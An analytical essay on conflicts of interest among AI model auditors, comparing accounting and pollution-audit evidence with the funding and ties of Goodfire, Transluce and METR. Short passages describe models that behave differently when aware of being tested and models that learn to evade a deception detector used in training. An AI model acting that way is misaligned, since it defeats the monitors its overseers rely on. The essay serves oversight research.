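The studies of accountants' consulting fees give the most reassuring results. Researchers often look at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may soon fail. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor protecting its fees would issue fewer. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between the warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or the two combined. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity*, followed American auditors up to 2011 and found little link after 2003 between an auditor's dependence on a client's fees and its warnings. However, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors with larger non-audit fees issued significantly fewer warnings.

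These null results deserve weight, but the studies tested a narrower question than the Gujarat experiment did. In every case the client paid the auditor, and the researchers compared larger fees with smaller ones, so they could not see what the same auditors would have written if someone else had paid. The measure may also be too weak to reveal a problem, a possibility that *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises about studies of this kind. People notice when a company goes bankrupt a few months after its auditor gave no warning. An auditor could therefore resist pressure from the client on such opinions and still yield to it on judgements that nobody will revisit.

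### Bias that the auditor does not notice

An auditor who writes down a dust reading without taking a sample knows the number is false. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that such deliberate corruption is the exception and that most professionals who slant their work believe they are being fair. These professionals look for evidence that supports the answer they want and scrutinise other evidence more harshly, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

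Small concessions then accumulate without the auditor ever having to decide to be corrupt, a process the article calls moral seduction. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. The next year, the client goes slightly beyond what the rules allow, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. By the third year, the auditor is approving a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding it together.

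Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested parts of this account. They gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those supposedly hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those supposedly hired by the investor. The gap is modest, but no money was at stake and the client was imaginary. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be cautious, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after Enron.

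In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. Afterwards, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, and earned extra money if they came close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

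The agents' pay made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents who received a flat fee favoured their side even though they had nothing to gain by it. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. Still, it suggests that working for someone can bias a person's judgement even if the fee is fixed, and that a bonus for accuracy may not correct the bias.

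If this is right, two popular remedies, heavier penalties and disclosure, are weaker than they look. Penalties deter people who know they are cheating. Disclosure warns readers, but Moore and colleagues cite evidence that readers struggle to discount biased advice, and that advisers may feel freer to give it once they have disclosed the conflict. Moore and colleagues propose instead that an auditor do no other work for the client, serve a fixed term during which the client cannot dismiss it, and then hand over to another firm. Nelson, replying to the article, wanted more data before any reform and more trust in the profession. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson's request for data was reasonable in 2006, when much of the evidence came from laboratory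 tasks. The Gujarat experiment has since provided data from a working market, though mostly about deliberate misreporting.

### Whether reputation keeps auditors straight

Auditors and rating agencies have a standard answer to all of this. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of rating agencies, states it clearly: the business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth losing it. The argument is stronger for a firm with many clients, because it loses little if one client leaves and could lose all of them if the public catches it lying.

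Standard & Poor's raised its ratings where the fees were large, even though the rating agencies had thousands of issuers to serve and famous names to protect. In *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that after Moody's listed on the stock market in 2000, its ratings became more favourable to issuers than those of Standard & Poor's, especially for clients with whom it had greater conflicts of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings predicted defaults any better.

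Moore and colleagues explain that concern for reputation may not keep auditors independent, because the loss of a client is immediate and certain, while a scandal is distant and may never come. As at Andersen, the partner who runs an account may also have more to lose than the firm does if the client leaves. The article reports that research on whether bigger audit firms resist pressure better had been inconclusive.

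Reputation failed to keep most audit firms in Gujarat accurate, but it may have rewarded the few that were. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) ranked 17 audit firms by how far their reports at ordinary plants differed from the re-checks. On average, 15 of the 17 reported less pollution than there was. A few were close to accurate, and these seemed to earn more. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the ranking went with about 12% higher audit pay, although the sample is too small to rule out chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The paper's best explanation is that cleaner plants paid extra for a trustworthy auditor to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide.

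A good reputation can be worth money to an auditor, but that depends on whose opinion counts. Most plants wanted an auditor known for leniency. Only plants that expected to pass wanted a strict one, because a regulator with real powers was reading the reports. The null results on accountants' fees are consistent with this, since readers find out when an auditor has missed a bankruptcy.

The reputation argument is harder to apply to frontier labs, because an auditor with so few possible clients would be badly hurt by losing one. A lab confident in its model might well pay for a strict auditor, as the cleaner plants did, but a lab with something to hide can hire a lenient one or none. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed no report in a given year, and the researchers found signs that the dirtiest plants were among them.

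### What carries over to interpretability

The re-checks worked because the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures. If one team measured 140 milligrams of dust and the other 300, somebody had made a mistake or lied. Interpretability researchers often have no agreed way to measure what they are studying. Anthropic's staff got two different rates of misaligned behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on whether they suppressed its awareness of being tested. If a second team used another method and got a third rate, the difference would not show that either team was biased.

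Some findings are easier to check because another team with the same model, data and code could rerun the analysis and compare the numbers. Rerunning it would catch fabricated results, the main problem in Gujarat, but not a well-run test of an unimportant question or a summary more favorable than the results support. The drug studies suggest problems closer to these last two. A lab could also refuse to give the second team access, whereas the colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat had the regulator's backing.

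Another possible test is a theoretical scheme, mentioned by Duflo and colleagues, in which whoever commissions an audit secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. For a language model, this could mean training in a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. The auditors would have to be unable to tell the altered model from the one going on sale, or they could be strict only with the altered one. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so finding it would be only partial evidence of skill on real models.

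Without checks like these, an AI version of the Gujarat reforms would lose two of its four parts, the re-checks and the pay for accuracy. A neutral body could still assign the auditors and pay them from a pool. Nobody tested those two measures alone in Gujarat, but they would probably still help, because an auditor who cannot lose the client has less reason to please it. The laboratory experiments are a reason for caution, though, because people judging cases with no clear answer leaned towards their own side even on a flat fee.

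All of this evidence comes from outside AI. A direct test would have several teams examine the same model with the same access and deadline, some paid by a lab and others by a neutral funder. Readers who did not know who had paid each team would then score the reports for severity. The sample would be small, because there are only a few frontier labs and not many more groups able to look inside their models, while the economists in Gujarat had 473 plants and dozens of audit firms.

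## Goodfire: Anthropic's shares, OpenAI's takeover talks and a contract

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, makes tools for looking inside AI models. Anthropic owns shares in it. OpenAI considered buying it, and Goodfire is now due to place researchers inside OpenAI as one of four outside groups that OpenAI calls embedded assessors. Whether these ties disqualify Goodfire as an auditor depends on which lab it would audit and on whether its work at OpenAI is an audit.

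Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let programmers inspect a model's activations and steer its behaviour. Its newer product, Silico, is an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a customer's own models, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. The tools include probes and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's activations into a larger number of separate features, in the hope that people can tell what each one represents.

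Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its public purpose is to advance humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. This legal form does not restrict who may own shares in the company or which customers it may serve.

### Where the money came from

*Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the company's first outside funding in August 2024. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and several other investors joined, including Menlo Ventures, which has also invested in Anthropic. Deng did not mention Anthropic.

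Anthropic was still connected to the deal. Eight months later, Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) described Menlo's part of the seed round as one of the first investments from its Anthology Fund, "which we co-lead with Anthropic". Co-leading could mean that Anthropic puts in money, helps to choose the companies, or both, and Menlo did not say which. Readers could not have learned from the 2024 announcement alone that a frontier lab co-led one of the funds behind Goodfire.

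Anthropic bought shares in Goodfire in April 2025, when the startup raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the other investors. The purchase was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Dario Amodei explained it by calling Goodfire's kind of interpretability research "among the best bets" for making opaque models understandable and steerable. A month earlier, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion and said it would spend part of the money on its own interpretability research, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'*.

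Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who handled the investment, took a seat on Goodfire's board. The announcements don't mention a seat for Anthropic.

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the company's largest round in February 2026, $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, led by the investment firm B Capital. Menlo and Lightspeed invested again, and the new investors included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Anthropic is not named, but the list of investors ends with "and others", so it may have bought a few more shares or none.

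### How much Anthropic might own

Neither Goodfire nor Menlo announced how much of the $50 million came from Anthropic. If it was $1 million, Anthropic would have supplied 2% of the round but bought less than 2% of the company, because the founders, staff and earlier backers kept part of it. Anthropic's stake would have been $1 million divided by the value of the whole company after the round, which Goodfire did not announce either. At a value of $250 million, for example, the stake would have been 0.4%.

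The next round would have reduced that percentage. If the $1.25 billion valuation included the new money, as such figures usually do, the new investors received $150 million ÷ $1.25 billion, or 12% of the company. Shareholders who did not buy more kept 88% of their previous percentage, so a 0.4% stake became about 0.35%. The table repeats this calculation for three possible values of the company in 2025. The last column uses a price of $5 billion, roughly what OpenAI later considered paying. These illustrative figures assume that Anthropic bought no more shares and that Goodfire issued none outside the February round.

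| Assumed value of Goodfire after the April 2025 round | Stake bought with $1 million | Stake after February 2026 | Worth at $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | 0.67% | 0.59% | $29 million |
| $250 million | 0.40% | 0.35% | $18 million |
| $400 million | 0.25% | 0.22% | $11 million |

If Anthropic had put in $5 million, every stake would be five times as large, and the last column would run from $55 million to $147 million. Each 1% of Goodfire would be worth $50 million at that price. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in a single month of 2025, so any of these sums is small for it, and it probably would not pressure Goodfire for the sake of its investment.

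A small shareholder can still have influence through the contract it signs when it buys shares. Investors in startups often negotiate the right to see regular financial reports. Some get a veto over a sale of the company or new share issues, though a holder of less than 1% would rarely get one alone. A company that invests in a possible supplier may also ask for early warning of any takeover bid. Such a warning would have been valuable to Anthropic in 2026, when OpenAI was the interested buyer. Anthropic's current holding is not public, nor are any information or veto rights that came with it.

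Menlo has more obvious power. It led the 2025 round, and its partner, Das, sits on the board, which would have to approve a sale and can replace the chief executive. Menlo also runs a fund with Anthropic and profits if Anthropic does well. Like any director, Das has a legal duty to Goodfire, and he has only one vote. But if the board had to discuss a damaging report about Anthropic, or an offer from Anthropic's main rival, his firm would have a financial interest in both Goodfire and Anthropic. Boards usually handle such conflicts by having the director leave the room.

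Under the SEC's rule on affiliates, Menlo's investment in Goodfire would count as Anthropic's own only if Menlo had a material stake in Anthropic and significant influence over it. Otherwise, only Anthropic's shares in Goodfire would break the ban on clients owning part of their auditor.

### The talks with OpenAI

In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. That summer, OpenAI's staff had been scrambling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times.

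The Information added in its newsletter that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Cammarata had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded the equivalent team at DeepMind. Another Goodfire researcher, Lee Sharkey, co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. The field is so small that almost any team good enough to inspect a frontier model will include former colleagues of the lab's staff.

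Rules like the accountants' on past employment would not necessarily bar former lab employees from auditing their old employer's models. Cammarata had left OpenAI by August 2024, when Deng quoted him as a former employee praising Goodfire, so he could assess a model that OpenAI built in 2026. Shares would be a harder problem, because anyone on the team who still held OpenAI stock from an earlier job would have to sell it first.

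*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post summarising The Information's report, says Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. This could mean that Goodfire's leaders thought they could do more good by working with many developers, or that they expected a higher price later. Either way, Goodfire's people gave up a lot of money, which makes the refusal better evidence of their intentions than a statement about independence would be. At a price of $5 billion, an employee with 0.1% of the company would have received about $5 million.

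OpenAI could still come back with another offer, so the tie remains. Talks that end without an agreement fall outside the SEC's ban on client ownership, yet the prospect of a sale could easily matter more to Goodfire's shareholders than any fee. If Goodfire found a serious fault in one of OpenAI's models, telling OpenAI privately would show a possible buyer that its tools worked, while publishing the finding would embarrass OpenAI and might lose the buyer. Goodfire would therefore have a strong reason to look hard for problems but a weaker reason to tell the public about them.

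If the sale had gone through, Goodfire could no longer have examined OpenAI as an outsider, and Anthropic would have had good reason to deny its rival's subsidiary access to its models. Anthropic would also have received part of the purchase price from OpenAI.

### Goodfire's job at OpenAI

The takeover talks became public on 16 November, the same day OpenAI announced a narrower arrangement with Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first outside groups to evaluate its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from within. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers complained that the groups would get much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September.

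According to OpenAI's description of the task, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to analyse the internals of models. The main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The primary audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make their models safer. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

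OpenAI has not described the method, but an interpretability team could use existing tools to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer regularly saves during training. The team can give the same questions to a series of checkpoints and apply a probe for, say, deception to each. If the signal begins to grow halfway through training, the team can look for the training examples that caused it. The developer can then remove those examples and train again from an earlier checkpoint. Tracing the behaviour to its source would be much harder with only the finished model, so this is a good use of access that few outsiders have had.

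Goodfire has also used its methods to change models during training. In its February 2026 announcement, it reports using signals from inside a language model in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards some answers over others, to halve the rate at which the model made things up. Goodfire calls this approach intentional design, which means using interpretability to decide what a model learns as well as to study the result. It sees this as the start of a better way to build AI.

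This would create two problems for a later audit. First, Goodfire would be judging its own work, as Andersen did with Enron's Raptors. Second, when a developer trains a model to avoid triggering a detector, the model may stop the bad behaviour, or it may learn to continue in a way the detector misses. The absence of a detection is then poor evidence of good behaviour, and an auditor would need a different detector that wasn't used in training. OpenAI has not said that it will use Goodfire's tools as a training signal, but "debugging" and "alignment" both suggest that somebody will change the models in response to what Goodfire finds.

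### Contract work or an audit?

Mowshowitz says the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He says he is happy that OpenAI is getting extra help with interpretability, and he does not mean this description as an accusation.

The description of the job mostly supports him. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean verifying a company's claims. Apollo's assignment contains four such claims, including that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. When Apollo publishes its reports, readers will be able to see whether it confirmed each claim, rejected it or could not tell. Goodfire's assignment gives it an objective but no claim to test. OpenAI drew a similar line when it described its outside testing in November 2025, saying that in independent lab work, outside teams apply their own methods to reach a claim or assessment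 about a particular capability.

Goodfire's findings also have a different audience, since they go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce plans to give its findings to both OpenAI and the public, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what conditions it worked under and what limits they imposed. If Goodfire found signs of deception in a training run and OpenAI fixed the cause, the arrangement would have served its purpose even if nobody outside ever heard about it. Users of the model would benefit, but a regulator who wanted to know how often OpenAI's training goes wrong would have learned nothing.

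Still, Goodfire has promised to publish, and its researchers may see more of a frontier model's internals than most auditors do. A serious finding from them could be more informative than a formal report by a team with black-box access. OpenAI also presents all four groups together as assessors that will "independently evaluate" its work. If Goodfire wrote that it had monitored a training run and seen no signs of deception, many readers would take that as an independent finding.

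They should be more cautious than that, because even if Goodfire's technical results are sound, readers cannot tell from its publications how many problems it found and did not write about. To know that, they would need a list of the questions agreed at the start and an answer to each, including the unwelcome ones. Under the announced terms, Goodfire is a research partner and toolmaker for OpenAI, and it would be a mistake to count it as a fourth auditor.

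### A rival among the shareholders

Anthropic is OpenAI's closest competitor, so its shares in Goodfire raise the opposite suspicion, that Goodfire might assess OpenAI too harshly or reveal OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic.

The first half of this argument is weak, because the shares entitle Anthropic to part of Goodfire's profits but give Goodfire no claim on Anthropic's. Goodfire's owners do not get richer when OpenAI does badly. If anything, Anthropic would gain a little as a shareholder if OpenAI became a large and satisfied customer of Goodfire. Menlo is the exception among the owners, because it has invested in both Anthropic and Goodfire and could lose on one what it gains on the other. Goodfire might also hope for Anthropic's business or investment, but it can hope for the same from OpenAI, which was recently prepared to discuss paying billions for the whole firm.

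Leaked secrets are a more reasonable concern. Goodfire's researchers will work with the internals of OpenAI's models during training, and a competitor could learn a lot from even a rough account of that training. The size of Anthropic's stake hardly matters, since one conversation would be enough to leak them. Ordinary precautions can deal with most of the risk. Goodfire can keep what its researchers see at OpenAI from its investors and board, and researchers who have worked there can wait before moving to a rival. OpenAI's announcement has a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company had such problems in mind.

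OpenAI's decision to give Goodfire access is also some reassurance about leaks and bias against OpenAI. OpenAI has the most to lose if Goodfire favours Anthropic, and it had spent months getting to know the firm as a possible buyer. But the decision doesn't show whether Goodfire might be too lenient with OpenAI.

Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI probably look worse than they are, but they give readers a reason to discount whatever it publishes about OpenAI's models. OpenAI's defenders could attribute a harsh report to Anthropic's shares in Goodfire, and critics could attribute a mild one to the takeover talks with OpenAI.

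### Other customers

Goodfire's defenders could answer that no single lab controls it. It has raised $207 million over three announced rounds, most of it in 2026, so it could survive the loss of any one customer for some time. It also works outside the frontier labs, and has named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. It identified a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by the biotechnology company Prima Mente. Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, an investment firm that joined the February 2026 round, also mention work on tuning models in financial services.

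This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic owns Goodfire in any meaningful sense, since a small shareholder with no announced board seat does not run a company with a dozen or more other investors. It is a less complete answer on dependence. A list of partners shows who works with Goodfire but not how much each pays, and some may be scientific collaborators who pay little or nothing. None of the three funding announcements gives the company's revenue or breaks it down by customer, so an outsider could not apply even a simple test such as the accountants' 15% limit. Investors who describe a broad market for Goodfire's tools also stand to gain if others believe them.

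Frontier labs matter to Goodfire's plans, however much they pay it today. When it raised the $50 million, Goodfire said it would speed up its research through "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". Intentional design is most valuable to the few companies that train large models. Goodfire may welcome hospitals as customers, but they will not make interpretability a standard part of building the most capable AI.

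The $150 million in venture capital makes Goodfire less dependent on fees than a small consultancy would be, but its investors expect to get their money back several times over, normally through a sale or a stock-market listing. The labs Goodfire might examine are among the companies with the most use for it and enough money to buy it. Goodfire has already refused one of them, but its investors may be less willing to turn down another offer in a bad year.

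### If Goodfire examined Claude

Anthropic's shareholding in Goodfire would be a much more serious obstacle if Goodfire were auditing an Anthropic model. The stake's small size would help with independence in fact, but not under a rule like the SEC's. Menlo's partner would also sit on the auditor's board, and a favourable report could raise the value of Menlo's shares in both companies.

Goodfire has not offered to do that job in its main public descriptions of its work. None of its three funding announcements mentions examining a Claude model. The systems that Goodfire and Menlo name include Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and DeepSeek's R1. Goodfire has also published research on Meta's Llama 3. R1 and Llama 3 are open-weight, so Goodfire did not need their developers' consent to study them.

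Goodfire calls itself a research lab and describes its product as an environment for designing models. It mentions auditing as something other people could do with its tools. Its safety statement describes a project with Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, in which the two companies turned features inside a model up and down to see what vulnerabilities this exposed. The statement also covers how Goodfire filters dangerous features out of Ember and how safety researchers can apply to study them. It does not address conflicts of interest or Goodfire's investors. Transluce, by contrast, has published a policy on its independence.

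A useful policy for Goodfire could be short. It would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's and Menlo's holdings, along with any special rights attached to them. Goodfire would also have to disclose takeover talks with any company whose models it was assessing, no later than when it published its findings. The policy would keep Das out of decisions about findings on Anthropic or OpenAI, and bar Goodfire from certifying Anthropic's models while Anthropic remained a shareholder. Goodfire could do all this without returning any money or giving up a customer, because certification is not its business.

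Goodfire's tools could still be used in an audit of Claude. A group with no stake in either company could license them, choose its own questions, run the analysis with Anthropic's permission and write the report. The group would have to test the tools first, for instance on models with planted faults, because the audit would miss whatever Goodfire's software missed. It would also need funding from someone other than Anthropic.

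## Transluce and METR: donors who hold shares in AI companies

Transluce and METR are non-profits, so a lab cannot buy shares in them as Anthropic did in Goodfire. Most of their funding comes from donations. Transluce accepts gifts from people who work at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR refuses such gifts, but its critics say that foundations that fund AI evaluators also own shares in the companies.

### Where Transluce's money came from in 2025

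In 2025 Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's revenue from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees provided another 6%. Transluce reports these figures in its independence policy and says that all of these gifts were unrestricted and that no AI company provided any revenue itself.

A third of Transluce's income comes from Anthropic employees, more than double the 15% threshold for safeguards in the accountants' code. The comparison is loose, because the accountants' limit applies to fees from a client and these were gifts from the client's staff. Anthropic cannot cancel its employees' donations as it could cancel a contract. But the donors still share an employer and probably own shares in it.

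How much this matters depends partly on how many people gave. Losing a single donor who provided the whole 32% would hurt Transluce much more than losing a few donors out of fifty. The policy requires Transluce to publish the percentage, but not the number of donors or the size of the largest gift.

If the donors' gifts rose and fell in proportion to Anthropic's share price, a report that lowered the price by 1% would cost Transluce about 0.3% of its income, and even one that halved the price would cost it only 16%. A more realistic danger is that the donors, who are colleagues, all think the same report unfair and stop giving together. Transluce would then lose the full 32% of its income that they provide.

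Donors who hold shares in AI companies might welcome a harsh report. Transluce also raises money partly on the good opinion of people whose employers it may have to criticise. In a comment on Transluce's page at Manifund, a fundraising site, Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez called its work some of the best safety research anywhere. On the same page, Transluce lists Perez and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the researchers who have publicly endorsed it. Both know the field well, so their praise is good evidence of Transluce's skill.

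Transluce had a fundraising target of $11 million for the year, and about 20% of its funding was earned revenue, which it hopes to build into a sustainable business. More than 25 organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have used its tool Docent, but no AI company paid Transluce anything in 2025. If the labs become paying customers, Transluce will depend on their fees as well as gifts from their staff.

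The gifts from Anthropic's staff also matter when Transluce examines OpenAI, as it is now doing from inside the company. Unlike most of Goodfire's owners, donors who own Anthropic shares could gain if a damaging report sent customers from OpenAI to Anthropic, its main rival. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Transluce will be too hard on it. Nobody has produced evidence that Transluce's donors think this way, but a reader who learned of the 32% only after a harsh report on OpenAI would have some reason to feel misled.

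### What Transluce's policy catches and misses

Transluce's policy allows more than its 2025 figures might suggest. Transluce may take money from AI companies as well as from their staff, including payment for evaluations and products. Its 2025 gifts are described as "unrestricted", but later gifts need not be. The policy forbids funding that would give the funder editorial control over Transluce's work or put a subject off limits. This prevents donors from requiring approval of the conclusions, but a donor who sets no conditions can still dislike a report and give nothing the following year.

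The disclosure rules are stronger. Besides the yearly percentages, Transluce must state in each evaluation whether it has received funding from the company being evaluated, that company's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. A report on OpenAI would therefore have to mention the Anthropic donors. Transluce must also label any evaluation that a company paid for, and require the company to include that label when showing the result to a regulator. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026.

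The main gap is that "developer employee" covers only people who worked for an AI company when they donated. It excludes former Anthropic employees who kept their shares, even if they left days before donating, and venture capitalists who invested in Anthropic but never worked there. The proportion of Transluce's income from people with a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore be higher than the published 38%. Transluce could close most of this gap by asking large donors whether they own shares in AI companies and publishing the total.

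Transluce also bars anyone who works for an AI company, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that company's systems. The rule applies to staff, board members and contractors, and it counts interests held through a spouse, partner or dependant. It is close to the SEC's rule for audit teams, except that the SEC bans direct investments of any size and Transluce does not define "significant".

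The policy does not exclude people because they once worked for an AI company. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety documentation for GPT-4o. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. The current policy would have excluded Hewitt only if he still worked for OpenAI or had a significant financial interest in it. His earlier work may well have made him a better evaluator, but readers would want to know about it.

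Finally, Transluce itself may not own equity in AI companies or any other asset directly tied to their value. If a donor gave it Anthropic shares, it could not keep them as an endowment that would grow with Anthropic's share price. Its donors can still hold such shares and gain when the price rises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Transluce could pass this test for an assessment of Anthropic only if gifts from a company's staff do not count as dependence on the company. Many outsiders would think that they do count when they make up a third of the evaluator's income. Transluce is better placed to assess OpenAI, whose employees gave 6%, provided that it is open about its donors at Anthropic.

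### What METR accepts and refuses

METR has stricter funding rules than Transluce. METR says it cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, and that it has never accepted funding from the companies. It does use large amounts of free access to their models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and the rest from donors.

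The words "at the direction of" prevent an OpenAI employee from putting money into a charitable account at another institution and telling that institution to send it to METR. The rule probably doesn't cover an employee who gives to a pooled fund and lets its managers choose the recipients, and METR lists pooled funds among its supporters. METR's funding page does not exclude donations from former employees or outside investors.

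METR has enough money to be selective about its donors. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than six times Transluce's target for a year. It needs a lot of money because it competes with the labs for staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, posting as elizabethbarnes, explains that it has to do so to keep up with safety arguments that are becoming more complex. Refusing the labs' money therefore leaves METR more dependent on its other large donors.

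Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in an online comment that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She had also signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause when she left the company. She assumed at the time that OpenAI could never use it to punish true and reasonable statements, and lawyers later told her that the agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI has since told her informally that it would release her from it. Such a clause could restrain an evaluator more directly than shares do, and it would not appear in any list of donors or shareholders.

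### METR's "reasonable person" test

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the assessment. They then imagine publishing all of it and ask, in the wording Bak-Coleman quotes, "would a reasonable person not affiliated with METR have materially less trust" in the result.

METR's test is close to the SEC's reasonable-investor test. It can catch conflicts that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship with the person whose work is under review. But the SEC can act against an accounting firm that applies the test wrongly, whereas METR applies the test to itself.

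People are also poor judges of their own bias. The buyers' agents in the experiment by Moore and colleagues greatly underestimated theirs. METR's staff could likewise underestimate their own bias when they imagine what an outsider would think of a colleague they trust.

METR partly makes up for this by promising to disclose unresolved conflicts in its reports, so that readers can apply the test themselves. But the wording Bak-Coleman quotes covers conflicts of the staff who work on an assessment. A foundation's shares in Anthropic would not belong to any of them, so staff could answer the question honestly without considering who funds METR.

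### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest published examination of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how these rules work in practice. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR needed mostly for data analysis.

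Bak-Coleman found in the disclosures METR published with the assessment that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The question on the standard AEF-1 checklist is only whether evaluators also work for the company during the assessment, so METR could correctly answer no.

METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, but the talks are a serious conflict of interest. On a team equivalent to two and a half people, one member can have a lot of influence. The harm a conflicted member could do depends on the task. Colleagues can rerun a benchmark calculation and catch a mistake, but they cannot easily check how someone weighed an interview.

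The main conclusion also required much judgement. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other assumptions about task difficulty gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have argued for a higher or lower figure without saying anything false.

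It is unclear which figure Anthropic would have preferred. A low one would have fitted its public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while a high one might have impressed investors before its stock-market listing but might also have alarmed regulators. Readers therefore cannot tell from the result whether the job talks had any influence. On METR's own test, many reasonable people would trust the assessment somewhat less after learning of the talks, and METR would have done better to keep that evaluator off the team.

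An AI version of the accountants' cooling-off rule would bar METR from assessing Anthropic for at least a year, but only if the evaluator took a senior post there overseeing the matters METR examines. The rule would not have covered the talks themselves.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted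 that the redactions made the work harder to check.

Readers who cannot see the evidence must judge a report largely by the character and circumstances of the people who saw that evidence. The job talks would have mattered less if anyone could have verified the report.

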